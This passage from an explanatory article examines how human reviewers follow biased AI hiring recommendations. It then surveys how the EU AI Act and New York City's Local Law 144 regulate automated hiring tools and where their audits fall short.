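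As with the advice about strangers' faces, these results show that people follow a system's recommendations, but don't establish that they come to share its preferences. The four good candidates were about equal, so reviewers could reasonably use the recommendation to break the tie without passing over a better candidate. They might resist more if the candidates were unequal. The system also never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the study can't show whether reviewers would catch a bad recommendation.

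The participants were also members of an online panel, not recruiters. The researchers discarded the 15% of scenarios in which participants picked the unsuitable candidate, and dropped others because of an error in the recommendations. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, but most participants had little.

One exploratory result suggests which biases reviewers miss. Some participants said the recommendations had not mattered to them. Extreme advice that matched the usual stereotype, with white men in the well-paid jobs and others in the badly paid ones, shifted these people's choices by only 4 percentage points on average. Extreme advice that reversed the stereotype shifted them by 49 points. These participants may have recognised the usual stereotype and discounted it. If so, reviewers would be poor at catching a bias they have no reason to expect, such as the rules that models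 invented about the villagers of Toma City.

Wilson and colleagues also report that taking an implicit association test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%. None of the individual comparisons was statistically reliable, so this is weak evidence for using the test to train recruiters. In an article for Brookings, they argue that rules requiring human review do not solve the problem. Reviewers also can't help applicants they never see, and with 2,400 applications per position, they may never see most of the people a tool rejects.

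### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its makers must manage the risks, examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the software so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions the danger that overseers will rely too much on the software's output, which is what Wilson and colleagues observed. It does not set a minimum impact ratio.

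The Act as passed applied these duties from 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so they may take effect for employers later than the original date.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. According to Mills, the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity, but the law doesn't forbid a tool with a low ratio. The law also doesn't require auditors to check for age bias, the subject of the group claim against Workday.

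The audits required by the law probably wouldn't have shown the gaps at pymetrics either. The city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from many employers, and its worked example appears to merge all their jobs into one total. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report each position separately. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

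Neither law contains a test for stereotyped descriptions. A tool that called every female applicant warm and every male applicant decisive, but recommended both equally often, would pass a New York audit with a perfect ratio of 1. A tool that only writes summaries might not need an audit, because the New York law covers tools that produce a simplified output such as a score or a recommendation. The European rules are broad enough to include such a tool if employers use it to evaluate candidates. Its maker might look for stereotyped wording when assessing the risks, but the Act doesn't say how to measure it. An auditor could measure it with matched résumés, as Keita and colleagues did.
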